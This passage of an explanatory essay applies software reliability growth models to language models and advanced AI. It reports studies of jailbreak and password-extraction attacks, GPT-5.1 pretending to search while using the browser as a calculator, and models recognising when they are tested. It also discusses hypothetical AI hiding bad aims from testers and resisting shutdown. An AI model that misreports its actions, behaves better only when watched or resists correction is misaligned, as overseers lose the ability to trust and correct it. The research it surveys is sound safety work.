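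Remote assistance becomes harder to provide when many cars need help at once. Koopman and colleagues warned in 2019 that a safety argument must allow for edge cases that occur together. A power outage can disrupt cars across a whole city within minutes, so a company with enough staff for an average day could leave many of them waiting.

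## Which assumptions hold for trained models

Growth models make six assumptions about faults, repairs and use, and some of these already hold less well for self-driving cars because of retraining. Language models provide better evidence on all six, because researchers can send a model the same request thousands of times, count the failures, and repeat the test on the next version.

### What would count as a fault

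A programmer can find the faulty line in ordinary code, change it and check that the failure has gone. Intel could similarly trace the Pentium's fault to missing entries in a table. A neural network's behavior comes mostly from millions or billions of weights set during training, and engineers can rarely identify one weight as the defect.

Researchers who debug neural networks often use "fault" to mean something else. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), the faults include a wrong batch size and a wrong learning rate, which are training settings. People can count these faults, but each one affects the whole network, so their number doesn't indicate how many kinds of input make it fail.

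A cluster of inputs that reliably cause the same failure is a closer match to a software fault. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took nine grade-school math problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They ran three small language models several times on each version and counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one of these, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Another model failed mainly when a recipe contained one cup of water, because it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons.

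Such a cluster looks much like a fault with a small fail set, but not all failures cluster this tightly. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly failures were spread over the values of each variable, on a scale where 0 means a perfectly even spread. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the most uneven variable scored 0.98 on one problem and only 0.21 on another. The clusters also depend on which variables the researchers chose, and the variables in real requests aren't labeled.

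A failure probability can be defined without counting faults. Like the average error of a driving model, it is a sum over all inputs, with each term the probability that a user sends input *x* times *f*(*x*), the probability that the model fails on it. This is still a measure of reliability under an operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) bases an assessment method on the same idea. The method works with any definition of failure, which is useful because language models seldom have a formal specification to violate. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, add that time is often a poor unit for such systems and recommend measuring errors per task.

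Without a number of faults, *N*, nobody can calculate how many remain or use Bishop and Bloomfield's bound of *N*/(e*t*). The Good-Turing estimator needs no growth curve, but it still depends on how people group failures. Suppose a model fails ten times in a million tests. The estimated failure rate after fixing all ten is still ten in a million if each failure is a different kind, but zero if they are all the same kind. For a trained model, people may not learn which grouping was right until they have retrained it.

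### A failure probability for every prompt

An ordinary program usually either fails on an input or doesn't, so *f*(*x*) is 0 or 1. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so *f*(*x*) can be anything in between. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls it the elicitation probability of a prompt, the chance that one reply to that prompt shows the behavior being studied. This probability is fixed as long as the weights and settings stay the same, so the assumption of fixed rates still holds, but for prompts instead of faults.

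Low probabilities are hard to measure even for a single prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, 500 replies have only a 5% chance of containing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples replies from the altered model, and weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it.

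The probabilities also vary widely between prompts, as fault rates do between faults. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Averaged over all the requests, however, the failure rate usually fell more slowly, as a power of *k*.

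They proved that the average falls as *k*^(−*b*) when the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), and that under mild conditions no other distribution produces this pattern. Littlewood's 1981 model, with its gamma distribution of fault rates, has the same mathematics. If *b* is 0.5, attackers need four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests on which they have not yet succeeded. For one small model, Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law. The attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so no very resistant requests slowed the average's fall.

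### Forecasting the worst prompt

A company that tests a thousand prompts may want to know about the riskiest of the next hundred thousand. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*:

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *cn*^(−γ)

They estimate *c* and γ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extend the curve. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce the behavior about 2% of the time.

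One test of this method used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

Small probabilities add up across prompts, so the riskiest prompt isn't the only concern. If a million users each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

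The method did worse on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if its first word was offensive. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

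This is the same problem as the hundred hidden faults in the earlier Goel-Okumoto example, and extrapolating the visible tail more carefully doesn't solve it. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the prompts about a substance from one instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts. That similarity may be why their forecasts were more accurate.

### Repairs that reach every prompt

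Editing a line of code normally affects only inputs that use that line or its results, but retraining a network changes weights that it uses for many unrelated prompts. Retraining to fix one failure can therefore fix others that nobody has seen yet, or cause new ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a small language model to keep a password secret and then trained it on attempts to extract 33 different passwords. The highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude on seven passwords that they had left out of the training. In a related test with a larger model, the original leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the retrained one never did. A growth model that assumed each repair removes one fault would have greatly underestimated the improvement. However, they tested the new passwords with the same families of attack as in training, so the experiment is weak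 evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

In their first attempts to retrain models on the toxic prompts, a penalty meant to preserve the models' other behavior acted on the wrong part of the reply, and the models stopped giving coherent answers. A gentler method with a corrected penalty left the models answering normally. The incoherence was obvious, but a repair that made one rare kind of request slightly more dangerous would be much harder to detect.

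In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model grade ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the number of replies per 100,000 that the grader marked as disallowed.

| Type of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
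| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Only two of the nine rates fell at every release, and six were higher at the end than at the start. A reliability growth curve would have described most of these rates badly, because it can only fall. The table doesn't show that attempts to fix particular failures backfired, since the releases were new models rather than repairs of one model, and users' requests changed too.

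A release can also introduce a new kind of failure. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI's researchers called this "calculator hacking" and knew of no other significant new misbehavior in ChatGPT over the four releases.

### When use differs from testing

A change of profile can be serious even for ordinary software. To rescale the worst-case bound for a new profile, Bishop assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its block of code runs. If block *j* has *Lⱼ* of the program's *L* lines, and runs *qⱼ* times per execution in testing and *q*′*ⱼ* times in use, the bound is multiplied by

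*S* = Σ (*Lⱼ*/*L*)(*q*′*ⱼ*/*qⱼ*)

Blocks that rarely run in testing can make up most of this sum. Bishop used three distributions of sensor readings to calculate the sum for a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor.

| Readings in testing | In use: evenly spread | In use: mostly extreme | In use: mostly central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mostly extreme | 3.2 | 1 | 6.2 |
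| Mostly central | 115 | 346 | 1 |

Central readings seldom trigger the code that handles extremes, and in 10,000 tests they never reached six of the 140 blocks that could run. Evenly spread readings were the safest choice for testing. Bishop used the measured rates of 12 known faults to simulate a switch from central to evenly spread readings. The simulated failure rate rose sharply but stayed below the rescaled bound. For the European Space Agency's antenna program, the multiplier was only 1.1 or 3.8, depending on which of two profiles came first.

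A neural network has no obvious equivalent of a block that only extreme inputs reach. The same weights serve many unrelated requests, so counting how often each part runs doesn't give a usable *S*.

A later method needs only a list of the kinds of input. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider a system that has passed *nᵢ* tests of each kind *i* without a failure. If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of use, an upper bound on the failure probability, with confidence 1 − α, is approximately

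max(*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) × ln(1/α)

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five kinds. If the mix of kinds in use matches the mix in testing, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.001. One kind had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that kind makes up 10.2% of use, the formula gives a bound of 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040, which is 40 times the original bound. Another 300 tests of that kind would have kept the bound to 0.0022.

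This could work for a language model if someone could list every kind of request it will receive. No tests cover an unforeseen kind, so the model might fail on every request of that kind. If such requests make up 1% of use, the bound on its failure rate can't be lower than 1%, however many other tests the model has passed.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models give extremely long or repetitive replies. They turned random numbers into prompts in a reproducible way, then searched in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the worst results and generating variations on them. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behavior that one prompt in 1,000 produces. Their estimates varied substantially with the way they generated prompts as well as with the model, so they treat the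 probabilities as a basis for comparing models, not as forecasts of what users will see.

Everyday use of chatbots seems to change slowly enough for old conversations to remain useful for estimating how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues took conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. For GPT-5.4, relying on conversations with GPT-5.2 would by itself have caused no error larger than about 2.5-fold. Even public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave estimates that were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private ones. The private data left out business customers, other companies' applications and conversations with attached files. The researchers also warn that their results don't show what happens when a model gains major new abilities to act.

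Attackers are a harder case because they look for prompts that work. A prompt that ordinary users would send once in a billion requests can become common the day after someone publishes it. A repair changes the profile as well as the model, since attackers drop the prompts that no longer work and try others. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt, and left adaptive attackers for later work.

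A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether another copy's transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

In the safety tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Recognizing a test need not change a model's behavior, but the graders judged that it sometimes affected GPT-5.2's decisions. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which is lower than its failure rate in real use. Rerunning real conversations reduced the problem and brought all three measures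 of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

### Failures that nobody records

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that an international safety standard sets for statistical testing, including an adequate way to detect failures. Their reactor protection system easily meets this condition, because it should shut down the reactor in every simulated emergency. There is no equally simple check for whether a chatbot has given a plausible but false answer.

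Missed failures slow a system's improvement and make it look more reliable than it is. A kind of failure that nobody ever notices is never fixed. If people notice only one failure in ten, a fault causes ten failures on average before anyone can fix it, which makes Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound ten times as high. The recorded failure rate is also only a tenth of the true rate.

Companies increasingly use language models as graders to look for failures, and these graders sometimes miss failures or flag harmless replies. The GPT-5.4 rate for self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add ten false cases per 100,000. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but still describe the rates as imperfect measurements. Their graders often need to read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and the researchers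 warn that future models may reason less openly.

An audit for new kinds of misbehavior also has a detection limit. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. Under that assumption, and allowing for chance, it would catch kinds that occur more than about three times per 100,000 replies. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

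Retraining also risks teaching a model to avoid whatever the measurement detects. Schwarzer and Niekum scored leaks by the first word-piece of each reply. In 170 of the original model's 388 leaks, the password appeared only later, so this score would have missed 44% of them. Training could have lowered the score by moving leaks further into the reply. They needed a second measurement, using full replies, to show that this had not happened.

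### A system that keeps changing

An ordinary program stays the same until someone edits it, even if its users change. A chatbot combines weights, hidden instructions, tools and safety filters, and a company can change most of these without retraining. Williams and colleagues found that the median swing in a misbehavior rate during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the instructions, other adjustments and shifts in use all contributed to the swings during deployment, and the data aren't enough to separate their effects. Someone who fits a growth curve as if each release were one fixed system would mistake some of these swings for the effect of a repair.

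When a model uses tools, its behavior also depends on the outside world. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. The problem is greater for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and network services. A language model can simulate the tools' responses. When it was given the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, a judge model mistook its simulations for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

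Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system for self-driving cars. This system might also keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because each update changes the failures the safety system has to handle.

Testing the new version directly avoids extrapolating from old ones. OpenAI now does this with past conversations as part of its safety review, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in seven of them. In predicting GPT-5.4's exact rates, though, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.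 The comparison didn't include a growth curve.

Harmless repair matters most of the six assumptions for trained models, because under it failures of old versions can be used as evidence about the current one. If a repair can change the failure probability of any prompt, a long record of fixes provides much less evidence about the current version.

| Assumption | Ordinary software | Trained models | Effect on a growth model's forecast |
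|---|---|---|---|
| Faults can be counted | Yes, once found, though the total is uncertain | No natural unit, though some failures cluster | Undefined if the model needs *N* |
| Each fault has a fixed rate | Roughly, while use is stable | Holds for each prompt while weights and settings stay fixed | Optimistic if testing misses rare kinds of prompt |
| A repair is local and does no harm | Often nearly true, but bad fixes matter at high reliability | Generally false, since prompts share weights | Pessimistic if the repair generalizes, optimistic if it does damage |
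| Testing and use share a profile | Achievable with effort, with large errors if it fails | Fair for everyday chat, poor for attackers, new uses and recognizable tests | Usually optimistic |
| People notice failures | Usually for crashes, less often for wrong results | Depends on imperfect graders and sometimes on readable reasoning | Optimistic if failures go unseen, pessimistic if graders raise false alarms |
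| The system stays the same between fixes | Usually true of the code | Often false, because instructions, tools and filters change | Undefined, since the error can go either way |

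## Whether fixing failures one at a time can make advanced AI safe

Even if retraining never caused new failures, developers who waited for failures would fix only the kinds that had already happened. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this leaves most of the risk in place. With what he adds in the comments, the argument runs as follows:

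1. Most of the risk from advanced AI lies in a huge number of situations that are each rare.
2. These situations go wrong for different reasons, so a fix for one does not help with the others.
3. People who fix problems as they come up can fix only those they have met, which are mostly the common ones.
4. Fixing problems as they come up therefore leaves most of the risk.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and almost nobody disputes the third. Wentworth supports the others with two examples, one about how large rare losses can be and one about how many rare causes there are.

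### The fire insurer

Wentworth imagines a fire insurance company that takes in $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months, but they reach about $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade. Claims of around *N* million dollars arrive every *N*^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. But fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so preventing the yearly ones does nothing about the ones that come once a century. After a few decades the company has eliminated 95% of the fires, but Wentworth says its expected profit is still minus infinity, as it was at the start.

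His frequencies don't give this result on the most natural reading. Suppose that claims reach *N* million dollars or more once every *N*^1.5 months, for every *N* above 1. Average monthly claims, in millions of dollars, are then at most

1 + ∫₁^∞ *x*^(−1.5) d*x* = 3

so the company loses about half a million dollars a month. For the average to be infinite, large claims have to thin out more slowly, for example by arriving every *N* months.

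Several commenters objected that real losses have a limit. One supposed that the company would lose $10 billion if every building it covered burned down, which at Wentworth's frequencies would happen about once in 83,000 years. Another pointed out that past claims could fit a power law perfectly even though policy limits cap the total. The table applies the $10 billion cap to both versions of the example.

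| | Claims of *N* million or more every *N*^1.5 months | Claims of *N* million or more every *N* months |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly claims without a cap | $3 million | Infinite |
| Average monthly claims with the cap | $3 million | $10 million |
| Share of the capped average from claims below $25 million | 80% | 31% |

The cap makes the expected loss finite, but the company may still face most of that loss after preventing the smaller fires. Preventing every fire that costs less than $25 million would remove most of the expected loss in the left-hand column but leave more than two-thirds of it in the right-hand column. So the example works only for some distributions of losses, and the common losses alone are poor evidence of which distribution is the true one.

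Wentworth also thinks the company ends up worse off in one respect, because it has lost the warnings that medium-sized fires used to provide. A commenter asked why small fires would have warned anyone about supervolcanoes. This is a good objection, because a small failure warns of a large one only if they have something in common, and then a fix for the small one may also help with the large one.

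In reply to the objection about caps, Wentworth agreed that losses are usually bounded. He wrote that most long-tail problems come from the combined frequency of many unrelated rare events, none of them enormous. He made an exception for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, because in those cases a single event can be what matters.

### A trillion places to fail

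The other example is a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. In *Value of the Long Tail*, an earlier post, Wentworth guesses that such a car would provide less than 10% of the value of a fully self-driving one, because somebody still has to sit ready to take over. He had seen the same problem at a mortgage startup, where each complication was uncommon but most loans had at least one, so most still needed a person. If 30 independent complications each affect 3% of loans, 60% of loans have at least one.

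The car's developers fix problems as they find them until most of the remaining failures come from interactions between several subsystems. With 100 subsystems and interactions among any six, Wentworth counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times, but even the number of distinct sets, about 1.2 billion, is far too many to fix individually.

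Suppose such interactions cause 30% of the car's failures and common faults cause the rest. Removing every common fault would cut failures from one in 100 trips to about one in 330. After that, if the interactions were equally likely to fail, a million further fixes would lower the failure rate by less than 0.1%.

A commenter replied that real failures in a car this unreliable are more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. He added that having many possible failures does not make them likely. Measurements of ordinary software support this point, since a few frequent faults caused most of the failures in the IBM product that Adams studied.

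Under the *k*/*t* law the failure rate keeps falling, so growth models also give no general support to Wentworth's claim that fixing problems will never push the rate close to zero. His claim does fit Koopman's example of 100,000 equally rare surprises. Nobody has measured which of these two patterns the serious failures of an advanced AI would follow.

The premise that fixes don't carry over to other cases is also less plausible for trained models than for code, as Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment suggests. But retraining can make a model worse on other cases, so doubting the premise isn't a reason to expect steady progress.

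### Software companies and thresholds

Wentworth asked how often people build highly reliable complex software by starting with something buggy and fixing problems until they stop appearing. He guessed "basically never", because such projects also use methods like formal specifications, proofs of correctness and tests designed to break the system. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah, his main opponent in the comments, replied that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they come up. Wentworth agreed but thought this showed only that their products don't need to be very reliable. If even one in a hundred bugs at Google, Facebook or Microsoft killed somebody, he wrote, lawsuits would have closed those companies years ago.

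The history of safety-critical software mostly supports Wentworth's view, though the Space Shuttle's engineers took an approach between the two methods. When they found a fault, they looked for similar ones.

Shah next argued that a product's value depends on reaching a threshold of reliability. A product might win 1% of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01% and 99% at 0.001%. He accepted that the required rate is often very low and that reaching it usually takes more work than people expect. But the threshold differs between fields, and in some fields testing and repair can reach it.

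Growth models show how much use it would take to bring the failure rate down to a threshold. Reducing it from 0.1% to 0.001% takes 100 times as much use under the *k*/*t* law, and 10,000 times as much if the failure rate falls with the square root of use. A popular product could easily get 100 times as much use, and perhaps 10,000 times as much.

A threshold for catastrophe would be much harder to meet. If AI systems carry out a billion important tasks a year and people will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in that year, the permitted rate is one catastrophe per 100 billion tasks. Even under the *k*/*t* law with *k* equal to 1, the rate would not fall that low until the systems had done 100 billion tasks, which would take a century at that pace. Shah's threshold is therefore a better reply to Wentworth on economic value than on catastrophic risk.

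### Slips and bad aims

Shah thought AI systems would quite likely make dumb mistakes, some of which might cost lives, but that it would be very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake. In his view, an AI would have to be trying to cause one, and it would need to generalize very well because it would have no earlier catastrophe to learn from. An AI that generalizes that well should also cope with rare situations, or at least learn from them as it meets them.

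He raised the main difficulty himself, which is that an AI's abilities might generalize well while its goals generalize badly. He found this plausible but thought the long tail gave little reason to believe it. People can often do a task without many mistakes once it has been explained, or at least know when they can't, and he thought this ability comes from general reasoning and knowledge that such an AI would also have.

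Wentworth answered by imagining an AI with unlimited data and computing power, which could predict the world by modeling every particle in it. People would still have to tell it what they want. Another of his posts, *Alignment as Translation*, treats this as a problem of translating between human concepts and whatever concepts the AI uses. As Shah summarized it in the Alignment Newsletter, the proposed methods reduce how much translation is needed, but none provides a way to make the first translation. Wentworth expected a long tail of cases in which the translation goes wrong.

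This shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee good aims, but it is weak evidence about any AI that people will build. Wentworth mostly conceded the second point. He thought there was a strong chance that predictive ability would be enough in practice, and at least a 20% chance that advanced AI would turn out aligned by default. He objected that nobody has a model of when predictive ability would stop being enough. Shah agreed that current knowledge doesn't justify confidence, but he distinguished this from predicting that things will go badly. By the end, the two disagreed much less than their opening positions suggest.

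Growth models don't help much with an AI that has bad aims, because they assume that faults behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing for them. The flawed Pentium, for example, got the same divisions wrong in testing and in use. A long record without failures is therefore evidence that any fault of this kind rarely causes failures. But an AI that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it could have a failure rate close to zero in testing and high in use, so even a long clean record would be almost no evidence that it is safe.

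An AI with a hidden aim could conceal failures from testers if it could tell when it was being tested. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 could distinguish traditional safety tests from real conversations almost perfectly, although this does not mean that it had a hidden aim. Retraining an AI to remove a failure could also teach it to avoid being caught.

The possibility that an AI has a bad aim is therefore a different objection to fixing failures as they appear, and in some ways a more serious one. It applies even without a long tail of rare faults, because one bad aim is enough to cause failures. Since the failures would share a single cause, one repair might be enough, if researchers could find that cause without waiting for it to produce a failure.

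### When there is no next version

Every growth model assumes that after a failure somebody is around to fix the fault and carry on. Suppose instead that a fraction *q* of failures cannot be followed by a repair. If these strike at random among the others, the chance of having had none by time *t* is

e^(−*q*μ(*t*))

where μ(*t*) is the expected number of failures so far. Take *q* to be one in 1,000 and use the earlier pair of curves. Goel and Okumoto's never expects more than 100 failures, so the chance of never having an unrecoverable one is about 90%. On Musa and Okumoto's, the chance of having had none is about 77% after 10,000 hours and 43% after a billion, and it keeps falling toward zero. Halving *q* would halve the expected number of disasters on either curve, so making failures survivable can be worth as much as making them rarer.

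The formula also gives some support for optimism. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah says that if AI develops gradually, systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they cause extinction. With *q* at one in 1,000, the first failure is almost certain to be a lesser one. But people must then fix the underlying cause, and Shah said only that they would presumably learn from the failure instead of just hacking around it. AI Impacts notes that he has more faith in researchers fixing problems as they come up than does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Asya Bergal, who interviewed Shah and other optimists, found that many of their arguments did not rest on detailed technical reasoning.

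A failure can destroy one organization while others survive to learn from it. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked about automated trading, and the reply described Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On August 1, 2012, the company deployed faulty software that sent unintended orders to the market. The problem was fixed after about 45 minutes, but the company did not survive. Traders elsewhere took it as a reminder to handle partly completed deployments properly. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no other company to learn from the failure.

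An off switch or an undo button would make many failures recoverable again. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he would favor this if bad translation were the main danger, but that it does not work against an AI that is optimizing for something, because such an AI might have reason to stop people from using it. Wentworth similarly worries that if the mechanism that lets an AI accept correction is inadequate from the start, people could not use it to correct its own flaws and would have to start again with a new AI.

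By 2025 Shah distinguished more sharply between failures that people can learn from and those they can't. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI capabilities to improve without large jumps relative to increases in computing power and research effort, which would let researchers test and correct their safety methods as they go. But they accept an "observe and mitigate" strategy only for lesser harms. For harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, they call for precautions before anything has gone wrong.

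Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that researchers have to develop their methods on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. If capabilities grow in small steps and bad aims show up while an AI can still be contained, developers could make many corrections before the first attempt that has to succeed. But those corrections might not help much if an AI behaves differently once it has a real chance of taking control. In reliability terms, this is a change of operational profile, and nobody can safely test the new conditions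 in full. Williams and colleagues' 2026 warning about models with major new abilities to act reflects a milder version of the same concern.
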